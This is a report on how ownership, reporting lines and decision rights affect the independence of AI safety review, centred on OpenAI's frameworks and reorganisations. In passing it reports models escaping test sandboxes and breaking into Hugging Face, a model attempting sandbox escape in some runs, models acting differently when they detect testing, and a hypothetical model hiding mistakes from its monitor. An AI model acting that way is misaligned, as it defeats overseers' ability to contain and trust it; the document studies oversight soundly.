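# How governance structures affect the independence of safety review in frontier AI labs

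## What safety review is and what makes it independent

In a safety review, reviewers assess how dangerous an AI model is and how well its safeguards work, and they advise or decide whether its developer may continue training it, let staff use it, or release it. At frontier AI labs, which develop models at or near the highest capability yet reached, most reviewers are employees. They apply a safety framework written by the company, a published document that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, and the company usually earns money sooner if they approve. Independence is the degree to which reviewers can reach, state and act on a judgement without control by those who gain from a particular answer.

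Six labs matter most here. Their owners and legal forms in late 2026:

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests) under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation.
- Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is also a public benefit corporation, with Amazon and Google among its investors and a trust without a financial stake that elects members of its board.
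- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and belongs to Alphabet, Google's listed parent company.
- Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a listed corporation in which the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the votes.
- xAI, the maker of Grok, is a subsidiary of SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk controls, which bought it in February 2026.
- Microsoft is a listed corporation with no controlling shareholder; it builds its own models and also holds a large stake in OpenAI.

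### One model's way to release

The review points are easiest to see in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), with the company's Astra model as an example. Some of the framework's details may be out of date, because OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had also dissolved its Preparedness team and given the duties to other groups, according to the machine-written summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The advisory group and the board committee in the 2025 text still appear in what OpenAI published that November.

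OpenAI first tests a model for three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" for a significant increase in an existing danger and "Critical" for a new kind of danger. Testers run automated evaluations on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, using the best tools they have, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each test has a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a slower investigation with human experts.

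In early August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical means, roughly, that a model with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack given only the goal. For a model at that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI called its finding preliminary and had not formally classified Astra, and according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused the activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Whoever words the finding can therefore affect whether development must halt.

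Testers then check the safeguards. If the concern is malicious users, they try to get past the model's refusals and measure how fast human and automated monitors catch abuse. If the concern is that the model itself will misbehave, they may build a deliberately hostile version and see whether the monitors detect it. A Safeguards Report then lists the ways severe harm could still happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that it works, and the remaining risk.

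Once it has both reports, the SAG can recommend release, request more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. Under the framework, the SAG should keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who decides whether to release and whether to accept the remaining risk. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can call for reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

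Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company issued in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, staff document why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The decision can also be to reject or delay a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

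### Why review starts before release

OpenAI's 2025 framework applied most of its requirements only at release. A model at the High level needed security controls during development, but most other safeguards were not required until people outside the company got access. The main exceptions were models at the Critical level and large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability.

That order was based on the assumption that an unreleased model can do little harm to outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI tools and held the answers to the test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* pointed out that the public had no access to these models. The article also describes less visible dangers. Researchers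 often work with variants that lack the usual refusals, which a malicious employee or an intruder could misuse. Models also write much of the code for their successors, so a model that subtly spoiled experiments could do damage that no release review would trace.

Internal use also widens a model's reach. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's staff can connect a model to the internet, their Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure once they start working with it. Training carries risk too. According to the same article, a configuration error on 20 September 2026 gave a model still in training limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

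By then the company had changed its view of when review should begin. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that no such run at the frontier should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI called this an aspiration. OpenAI's November post describes three stages, which are research in closed environments, use by employees, and release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next. The post says only that the SAG "may" review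 these determinations, whereas in the 2025 text the group assesses every deployment within the framework's scope. The difference could be loose drafting in a blog post or a real change.

### Advice and decision rights

A decision right is the recognised authority to approve, delay or stop something, while a right to advise is a right to be heard before someone else decides. Companies' descriptions of safety review easily blur the two, since "the safety team reviews every model" is true whichever right the team has.

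The SAG advises on releases, but OpenAI's leadership can decide without its participation, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The SAG does make some smaller decisions itself. It approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm might come about, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. If it decides that a model falls outside the framework, the model needs no Capabilities Report.

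Advice can still carry some weight if it is documented. OpenAI has committed to documenting the reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendations, within limits for sensitive material. If the chief executive overrules the group, the board can request the record. Leaving the decision to one executive also makes it clear who is responsible and prevents a committee from stalling a release by never finishing its work. The drawback is that the person who weighs the safety evidence is also responsible for the company's revenue.

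Other labs' decision structures are often less clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Ten earned at least half marks for setting out how go/no-go decisions work, but the study found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Even at Anthropic, where a Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving training and deployment decisions, the researchers could not tell whether the officer belongs with those who decide or with those who advise and challenge. The scores cover only what the companies wrote down, and their practices may be better or worse.

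### Five parts of independence

The independence of safety review consists of decision rights, the reporting line, access to evidence, protection from dismissal, and outside checking. These can fail separately, so in each hypothetical case below, one fails and the other four stay intact.

The reporting line is the chain of superiors who set a reviewer's tasks, budget, pay and tenure. Suppose a lab's reviewers can veto any release, open any file, and work alongside an external assessor, and nobody can fire them without the consent of an outside panel, but they report to the head of product. In the month before a major launch, he assigns them thirty minor updates to check, which leaves them two days to review the new model. They find no problems in that time and approve it.

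Suppose instead that the reviewers report to someone with no stake in the launch but have no veto over it. They spend six weeks on the model and conclude that its safeguards fail, and the outside assessor agrees. The chief executive reads both reports carefully and still releases the model.

A reviewer may not see the evidence she needs, even if nobody overrules her. Suppose a reviewer with a veto and a secure job receives a table of test results from the training team. The team has filed the runs in which the model left its test environment under "infrastructure errors" and omitted them from the table. She approves the model in good faith. The outside assessor, who starts work after the launch, finds the missing runs three months later.

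Protection from dismissal matters most after a reviewer blocks a release. A reviewer might report to a board committee, have full access to information, and have an outside assessor's support for her decision. But if her contract lets the committee dismiss her without giving a reason, it could still do so after a few weeks of complaints from investors. Her successor would have the same powers but, knowing what happened to her, might hesitate to use them.

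Outside checking guards against errors that insiders share, and it gives the public more than the company's word to rely on. Suppose a review team reports to the right people and has a veto, full access and secure jobs, but all its members came from the group that built the main safety test. They trust the test, but it misses a whole class of attacks. Because nobody outside the company ever runs a different test, the same mistake is repeated with each new model.

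Outside checking can also be more or less independent. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its work from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, may publish its findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the agreements but objected that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

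### Independent, competent, cautious

An independent reviewer can still be wrong. Nobody can test a model in every situation it might face, so reviewers rely on proxies, which sometimes make a model look safer than it is and sometimes less safe. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Even a fully independent reviewer who took those test results at face value would have judged the models too harshly.

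Reviewers on a lab's payroll can still be right and deliver unwelcome answers. People inside OpenAI made the finding on Astra and decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, although the company stood to gain from releasing both. These are the company's own accounts, however, and outsiders cannot count the warnings that never became public.

An independent reviewer is not always more cautious than the lab's managers. Managers may want to withhold a harmless model because they fear bad publicity, and the reviewer should still conclude that the model is safe to release.

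A hypothetical example illustrates how a reviewer's competence and independence together affect how much its approval should reassure an outsider. The example compares three reviewers and assumes that one model in ten is dangerous.

| Reviewer | Dangerous models approved | Safe models approved | Chance that an approved model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and independent | 20% | 90% | 2.4% |
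| Equally skilled, but superiors suppress half of all objections | 60% | 95% | 6.6% |
| Independent but unskilled | 80% | 90% | 9.0% |

Before any review, the chance was 10%. On these figures, the unskilled reviewer's approval provides very little evidence despite her independence, and the approval of the skilled reviewer under pressure provides somewhat more. If superiors suppressed every objection, approval would leave the chance at 10%, however good the reviewer. An outsider who sees only approvals cannot easily tell which of the three cases applies, and this is the main reason to examine how a lab organises its review.

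### Two ways to organise judgement

In a collegial organisation, qualified peers decide by discussion and consent. Authority comes from recognised expertise, and no member can simply order another to change a professional judgement. In a safety review of this kind, the researchers who know the model best meet to argue over the test results, and they hold the release until the objectors are satisfied or give way. Such groups can be slow, and peers who have worked together for years may share the same blind spots.

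Bureaucratic management, a neutral term here, means ranked offices, written rules and instructions from superiors. A reviewer in such an organisation has a job description, a form to complete and a deadline, and her superior can change her task or decide the question without her. The advantages are that the organisation keeps records, everyone knows who is responsible for what, and written rules can bind superiors too. Labs mix the two patterns. OpenAI's advisory group weighs evidence much as a panel of peers would, but its chair makes the group's final decision and the chief executive can overrule it.

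## From peer judgement to management hierarchy

Sociologists developed their accounts of peer judgement and management hierarchy by studying governments, churches, universities and law firms, long before AI companies existed. These accounts help explain how a dozen researchers who argue over results can become, within a few years, a company where a superior settles such arguments.

### Officials and peers

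The standard description of bureaucracy comes from the German sociologist Max Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. He defined a bureaucracy as having ranked offices, written rules, and salaried staff appointed for their technical qualifications. Officials own none of the equipment they work with, and their promotion depends on the judgement of their superiors. For a safety reviewer, promotion may matter more than direct orders, because a reviewer who knows who will decide on her next post may change a finding without being told to.

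Weber thought hierarchy and independence could coexist, though. Some officials, such as judges, have rights to their office, and he thought the normal purpose of these rights was to keep their conduct objective and independent.

Weber used the word collegiality for several arrangements. In ancient Rome, two consuls held the same office and each could veto the other. In the more common modern form, a decision is valid only if several people take part in it, deciding by majority or unanimously. He thought such bodies weighed decisions more thoroughly than a single head would, but were slow and divided responsibility until, in a large body, it almost disappeared. He expected single heads to replace them wherever speed mattered, as had already happened in Prussian district government. Talcott Parsons, who wrote the introduction to the English edition of *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*,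 added that one member of a body of equals tends to become its chief, citing the British prime minister.

Weber also considered expert bodies that only advise, which is roughly the position of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. He thought such a body always helps to consolidate the chief's power if each expert has a speciality and the chief is free to reject the advice, because the chief becomes better informed without giving anything up. A chief may even want advisers who disagree, because he learns more and can play them off against each other. But advice can become binding in practice. The Roman Senate was formally an advisory body, but it controlled the state's finances and its members came from the same class as the magistrates they advised. In time, the magistrates had to follow its resolutions. People may also blame a chief who ignored advice if his policy fails. So the strength of a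 lab's advisory group may depend largely on things outside its formal powers, such as whether it controls any computing budget and whether anybody will later read its advice.

For the peers' side the usual starting point is a 1989 paper by the sociologist Malcolm Waters. Sahlin and Eriksson-Zetterquist (2023), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on university government, set out the six features he gave to a collegial organisation:

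- Authority rests on theoretical knowledge that is specialised, complex and hard to reduce to routine.
- Members are professionals. They start as apprentices, and their commitment to the vocation governs their work more than a contract or outside interests do.
- Members are formally equal, and no field of expertise ranks below another, although people still compete for prestige.
- The group controls and polices itself and takes no direction from outside.
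- Colleagues can examine and criticise each other's work.
- Decisions are legitimate only when all members take part and the whole body supports them.

The reason for insisting on consensus is that the members are specialists. None of them knows enough to judge the whole question, so a majority could outvote the only member who understands the danger, such as the one expert on computer intrusion.

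These six features describe a pure case. *Collegiality as political work* (Denis, Veronesi and colleagues, 2019) argues that professionals have to establish this way of working inside an organisation and keep defending it against other ways of governing work. A lab therefore doesn't become collegial just by hiring many people with doctorates.

### Mixed forms

*Structure in 5's* (Mintzberg, 1980) sorts organisations into five types, and most organisations full of experts are a mixture of them. One type, the professional bureaucracy, fits hospitals and universities, where people coordinate through standardised skills. A surgeon and an anaesthetist can work together without a manager's instructions because each knows what the other learned in training. The standards for these skills come largely from self-governing professional associations outside the organisation, according to *Mintzberg's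 Organizational Configurations*, a teaching summary by The Business Professor. A machine bureaucracy, Mintzberg's type for standardised routine work, writes its own standards.

Unlike surgeons, safety reviewers at AI labs have no professional licence, so they can't refuse a manager's order to skip a step by saying they would lose it. They also apply a framework that their employer wrote and can change.

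Professionals can keep control as their organisation grows. *Hybrid management, organizational configuration, and medical professionalism* describes a new clinical directorate in Portugal where medical professionals controlled a layer of middle managers. The directorate added standards for results to the existing standards for skills. A lab could in principle do the same, with managers who organise the reviewers' work and answer to the reviewers.

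The French sociologist Emmanuel Lazega treats every organisation as a combination of bureaucracy and collegiality. In *Bureaucracy, Collegiality and Social Change*, bureaucracy handles routine tasks through hierarchy and impersonal dealings, while collegiality handles new problems through committees, deliberation and personal relationships. The two exist in layers, so a mostly bureaucratic organisation can contain "collegial pockets". Lazega calls people who work in two layers at once vertical linchpins. A head of safety who debates results with researchers and also meets with executives would be one. Such a person can get a concern past several levels of obstruction, but the role is exhausting and much depends on who holds it. If the executives replace her with someone the researchers don't trust, the researchers lose that route for raising concerns.

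Managers can also introduce collegiality. *Two definitions of collegiality and their inter-relation* (2011), a study of priests in a French Catholic diocese, distinguishes between collegiality as an organisation that peers develop through their shared work and collegiality as a procedure that managers use. It warns that relying only on the managers' version risks making the experts' work sterile. In a lab, the peers' version might be five researchers who start meeting because a test result worries them, and the managers' version a committee with appointed members, an agenda and a deadline. OpenAI's advisory group is closer to the committee, and would be even if those five researchers sat on it.

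### Why decisions move to managers

Four pressures do most of the work: growth, the need for capital, secrecy and release schedules.

Organisations develop hierarchies as they grow partly because discussion among all staff becomes impractical. Ten people form 45 pairs, a hundred form 4,950 and a thousand form almost half a million. If everybody speaks for five minutes, a discussion among ten takes less than an hour, and one among a hundred takes more than eight. So the organisation splits into teams, and somebody has to report results between them. A reviewer who used to hear a colleague's doubts about an experiment now reads a manager's summary, in which the doubts may take up one line or none. Peers also no longer know each other's work well enough to judge it, and managers take over decisions on pay and promotion. The reviewer's task becomes clearer, but she sees less of the organisation's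 work and depends more on one manager.

Capital affects who can act on a judgement. A mathematician who falls out with her university can continue her work with pen and paper, but a researcher who studies frontier models needs the model and many expensive computers, which belong to the company. In *Embarked on social processes (the rivers) in dynamic and multilevel networks* (2020), Lazega reports a milder version of this dependence among 126 leading French cancer researchers. Among the less prominent of them, only those in large, well-connected laboratories caught up with the leaders on journal impact scores over time. The laboratory's size and resources seemed to matter more than a researcher's own standing among colleagues. Lazega calls impact scores an unreliable measure of quality, and cancer laboratories differ from AI companies, but the mechanism easily applies to both. Investors who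 pay for computers expect a return, and the executives who answer to them decide which experiments get machine time. A reviewer can therefore be free to voice a suspicion but lack the means to test it.

Secrecy removes peers who could check a safety reviewer's work. Waters's scheme requires that colleagues can examine the work, and Sahlin and Eriksson-Zetterquist stress that many of those colleagues are in other organisations, where they review papers or attend conferences. A lab that keeps its methods from competitors cuts these people off, and if it also restricts information internally, even fewer colleagues can examine the work. A detailed account of how to get weapons advice out of a model is dangerous in itself, so Weber's view of official secrets as a product of the striving for power is too harsh here. But secrecy has much the same effect on judgement whatever the motive. If a reviewer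 can't show her evidence to anyone competent, nobody can correct her or back her up. The manager also determines who is in a position to object to a result by deciding who sees it.

A company that has promised a product by a certain date needs someone who can decide by then, even with objections still open. Peers who decide by consensus may not agree in time, or at all. Weber considered the need for rapid, clear decisions the decisive reason why single heads replaced collegial bodies. Frequent releases also make review more routine, which suits bureaucracies, and managers turn last year's discussion into this year's checklist. With a checklist, a tired reviewer won't forget a test and an impatient superior will find it harder to drop one. But the reviewer now has to establish whether the model passed the listed tests, which is a narrower question than whether it is dangerous. She looks for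 dangers that nobody has listed only if she has time left over.

The pressures also reinforce each other. Investors fund growth and want releases, and rivals find something worth copying in each release, which makes the lab more secretive about the next one.

### OpenAI

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. It said it would encourage its researchers to publish their work. OpenAI quickly outgrew that form, as staff numbers from company statements and press reports show.

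| Date | Staff | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 9 named founding researchers and engineers | Nonprofit laboratory |
| March 2019 | about 100 | Capped-profit company under the nonprofit |
| January 2023 | about 375 | Two months after ChatGPT's release |
| November 2023 | about 770 | Product company |
| September 2024 | about 1,700 | Product company |

At OpenAI, the need for money seems to have come before growth, and that order matters for the theory. It changed its legal form when it had only about a hundred people, few enough to meet in one room. It said it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and for attracting staff, so it created a company that could take investors' money and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and OpenAI began selling access to its models in June 2020. Most of the growth came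 after ChatGPT.

OpenAI's move towards products had not made its safety reviews much shorter or less thorough by early 2023. In February 2019, when it had hardly any paying customers, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the model in stages over nine months, until November. By the time GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, OpenAI had paying customers, but it still took about seven months to release the model, in March 2023. That review was far more organised and included testing that involved more than 50 outside experts. Two models are limited evidence, though, and GPT-4 finished training before ChatGPT's success set off a race among the large technology companies.

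The early laboratory was not collegial in Waters's sense either. In 2017 four leading founders negotiated over who would control a future for-profit company, and the several dozen employees had no vote. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive, and he left the board in February 2018 after the others refused. Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in February 2020 that employees' pay depended partly on how well they had absorbed the charter, the company's statement of principles. Denis and colleagues mention the general danger that people can use norms of collegiality to discipline or exclude colleagues.

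*Karismaattinen, kollektivistinen ja kollegiaalinen organisaatio* (Koskinen, 1995) distinguishes charismatic organisations from collegial ones, and early OpenAI looks like a mixture of the two. Researchers had a lot of freedom in their daily work. But many of them had joined because they trusted a few founders and their mission, and personal trust in a leader is what Weber meant by charismatic authority. If researchers' freedom depends on a founder's goodwill, they lose that freedom when the goodwill ends.

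### DeepMind and FAIR

DeepMind was founded in London in 2010 as a company with investors. When Google bought it in January 2014, the founders obtained a promise of an ethics board, and they then spent years seeking separate legal status. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed, among other ideas, a structure like those used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff that spring. DeepMind had little to bargain with, because by then it had about 1,000 employees and depended on its parent company's money. It lost roughly £477 million in 2019, the same year its parent waived repayment of £1.1 billion in loans.

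Success would have separated the laboratory from its owner, but would not by itself have made DeepMind's safety reviewers independent of DeepMind's leaders, who would still have set their tasks and budgets. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and said this would speed up its progress. In October 2024 it also moved the Gemini app team into the merged unit, so the people who judged the models now worked for the same executive as the people who had to deliver one of Google's most important products.

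FAIR, Facebook's research laboratory, came closest to Waters's description. Its first director, Yann LeCun, kept his professorship at New York University when he founded it in December 2013, and its researchers chose many of their own topics and published openly. Their standards came from academic peer review, outside the company, as in Mintzberg's professional bureaucracy. But this collegiality did not extend to the rest of Facebook, where other managers decided what the company released and Zuckerberg controlled the shareholder vote.

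In 2022 Meta, as the company is now called, put FAIR into the division that makes headsets, and in early 2023 it set up a separate product group for generative AI. In June 2025 it created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, previously head of the data company Scale AI, and in August it made FAIR one of four groups within it. In October it cut about 600 jobs in the new organisation, including some at FAIR, but none in the new group that was building its main models. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Weber gives much the same reason for preferring a single head, but Meta's organisation was shrinking, and competition explains the change better than size does. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start his own company.

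At FAIR, the move to management hierarchy probably weakened safety review less than it weakened research, because FAIR's scientists had never had the right to stop Meta's products. Researchers at the other two labs gave up some freedom to choose problems and publish answers, but they also could hardly ever, as a body of equals, block what the founders or owners wanted.

### The case for the official

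There are also good reasons not to want such a body. The professionals Waters describes begin as apprentices to older members, so they are likely to pick up their elders' beliefs. Colleagues in an AI lab may also be friends, share an enthusiasm for the technology and own stock in the company. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. Committee members who own shares have a financial interest in a model's release, even if none of them has authority over the others. Even near-unanimity is hard to interpret. When more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees demanded the return of their dismissed chief executive in November 2023, they may have acted from good judgement, from loyalty or with a pending share sale in mind.

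Peers without formal ranks still have informal ones. In *Introduction : Collegial Phenomenon*, Lazega studied a self-governing corporate law partnership. He found that the partners monitored each other and sanctioned those who did too little, but a few partners did much of the regulating, and the firm had to balance the power of the "rainmakers", who bring in the clients. A lab's rainmaker might be the researcher whose model everyone hopes to release. A junior colleague who thinks the model is unsafe has only her personal standing to set against his. Weber noted that collegial bodies have often served privileged groups that wanted to protect their position, and he denied that such bodies were specifically democratic.

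Groups of this kind also tend to keep poor records. If eight people settle a question over lunch and the model later causes harm, nobody can establish who objected or what they knew, and a person who had doubts may have left the company by then. A bureaucracy keeps files that remain available after its staff change.

A formal office can protect a safety reviewer. Her duties define what she must examine, and a written rule can entitle her to see the evidence. Objecting is part of her job, whereas the same objection among friends can look like disloyalty. She may also gain influence over time. Weber thought that a trained permanent official usually gets his way in the long run against a minister who is not a specialist, and a reviewer who has stayed through several changes of product leadership would have a similar advantage.

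This case is weakest on dismissal. Weber's ideal official is hard to remove, but Weber added that employers, especially private ones, sometimes have the right to end the appointment. A lab that gives its reviewer a title, a form and a deadline but can dismiss her at will has adopted bureaucracy's controls without the job security that protects judges.

### Nine reviewers who think alike

Suppose nine equally skilled reviewers each estimate how dangerous a model is, and the lab takes the average. If their errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the variance of the average (the usual measure of the size of its error) is one ninth that of a single reviewer's estimate. If all nine trained in the same place and trust the same flawed test, they err in the same direction, and averaging removes much less of the error.

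Let n be the number of reviewers and r the correlation between any two reviewers' errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The variance of the average is then one reviewer's variance multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. A group of m reviewers with unrelated errors would have one reviewer's variance divided by m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent reviewers that the group is worth:

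effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For nine reviewers with r = 0.5, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 9 / 5 = 1.8.

| Reviewers | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

These figures are illustrative because the values of r are assumed. Real reviewers also differ in skill and don't simply average their views. Still, the table shows why a large panel can be poor protection, since at r = 0.5 a panel of any size is worth no more than two independent reviewers.

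By this calculation, nine reviewers still count for more than a single manager, who is one reviewer at best. Hierarchy can also raise r, because nine people who know which answer their shared superior wants are likely to lean the same way. Adding an outsider helps more than adding colleagues. A tenth reviewer of the same kind raises the effective number from 1.80 to 1.82. A tenth reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the others' raises it to about 2.2 if the lab weights all ten estimates equally, and to 2.8 if it gives hers a little over a third of the total weight.

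## Where safety reviewers report

Managers decide which questions safety reviewers work on, how many people help them, how much computing time they get and whether they are promoted. Each of these decisions can change what the reviewers find, so managers rarely have to tell them what to conclude.

### Influence without orders

Computing time is the easiest to quantify, because some dangerous behaviour appears in only a small share of runs. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox, a closed test environment, in 1.5% of test runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one attempt in n runs is 1 − 0.985ⁿ.

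| Test runs | Chance of seeing at least one escape attempt |
|---|---|
| 20 | 26% |
| 50 | 53% |
| 200 | 95% |

A reviewer who gets only 20 runs will probably report, honestly, that the model never tried to escape. Her manager may have limited her runs because he gave the machines to the team with the nearest deadline, not because he wanted that result.

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. When he left in May 2024, he said the team had been "struggling for compute". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* pointed out that OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the company's computing power.

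A superior can also leave posts empty when people quit, which reduces how much the remaining staff can examine, whether or not anyone intends that. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that the staff working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI's whole staff more than doubled between November 2023 and September 2024. If his first figure describes late 2023, the share of staff on this work fell from about 4% to about 1%. Kokotajlo had left in protest and the count depends on whom he included, so the figures are rough.

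Limits on publishing also make a reviewer more dependent on her superiors. A reviewer who publishes has a reputation outside the company that she can use to find another job. If her work stays internal, her career depends much more on her superior's opinion of it. Miles Brundage, who led a policy team at OpenAI, left in October 2024 after more than six years. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research.

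Promotions can gradually reduce the number of formal objections without anyone in the company intending it. Suppose two reviewers have the same doubts about two launches. One writes a formal objection each time and delays both. The other mentions her doubts in a private chat and lets the launches proceed. Their manager sincerely considers the second reviewer a better collaborator and promotes her. After a few such rounds, the people who write formal objections have left or stopped writing them.

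### Three places for a reviewer

To illustrate the main reporting arrangements, suppose that in the third week of training, a model starts to hide its mistakes from the software that monitors it.

If safety is part of the research department, the reviewer sits near the people who train the model and hears about problems the same day. She can suggest a change while it is still easy to make. But if the fix would take a month, the head of research decides whether to do it, and he has promised the model by a certain date and sets her pay. She may also have to judge a safeguard that she helped design a few months earlier.

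A reviewer in a separate safety department reports to a manager who has no launch date to meet. The manager can take the reviewer's objection to the chief executive as a dispute between departments of equal rank, and can shield the reviewer from the researchers' irritation. But the reviewer may not learn of a problem until the next checkpoint, perhaps six weeks later, and then from documents the training team wrote. Researchers who see the department as a hurdle will tell it as little as they can.

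A third possibility, familiar from banks, is a risk officer with direct access to the board. The officer collects findings from reviewers wherever they work and can take a concern to the directors without the chief executive's permission. This helps only if the officer has staff who can run their own tests. Who sets the officer's pay also matters. If the chief executive does, taking a concern to the directors might end the officer's career.

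### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has moved towards the first arrangement since 2024. The teams it has dissolved over that period, which critics often list, did different kinds of work, and most did not review models for release.

OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, which did long-term research, on 17 May 2024, after its leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had resigned. The company said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that day that Leike had written that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer counted eight recent departures of people known for their concern about safety, including two whom OpenAI had reportedly fired over alleged leaks. It also found that only three of ten people who had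 contributed to a December 2023 Superalignment announcement, excluding administrative and communications staff, still worked at OpenAI five months later.

OpenAI next broke up Brundage's team, AGI Readiness, when he left in October 2024. In February 2026 it disbanded its 16-month-old Mission Alignment team. Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that the members had moved to other roles and that their leader, Joshua Achiam, had become "chief futurist". The company attributed the change to routine reorganisation in a fast-moving business. None of these three teams approved releases. Their loss affects safety review mainly because fewer people remain who can follow a reviewer's reasoning and support her in an argument.

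The July 2026 change went further, because it involved the people who test models before release. Wired reported on 10 July that Johannes Heidecke was leaving. He had led Safety Systems since 2024, and his work included the evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, previously vice-president of research and head of alignment, in a new post as vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. *OpenAI safety head Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle, says Wired* (Wong, Bloomberg) relied on Wired's account of the memo, so it does not independently confirm the story. However, OpenAI did not dispute it, and Chen gave Wired a statement explaining the change.

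The next report is disputed. On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after its models had broken into Hugging Face, and had described the move as streamlining before a public share sale. The team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* without asking OpenAI for comment, which its publisher, The Next Web, later admitted was a mistake. The OECD's summary of the event treats the team's dissolution as a fact.

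OpenAI replied on 18 August: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report when OpenAI denied it.

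Both sides agree that different senior people now handle different risks, but they disagree over whether those people still form a team. Constantin argued that no single team has the whole picture any more, and OpenAI's answer is presumably that Jain has it. Whether anyone has the whole picture matters most for dangers that span more than one specialist's area. Suppose a model is fairly good at planning biological experiments and at breaking into laboratory computers, but is below the threshold for each. Two specialists could each correctly clear it, and somebody would still have to ask what a criminal could do with both abilities.

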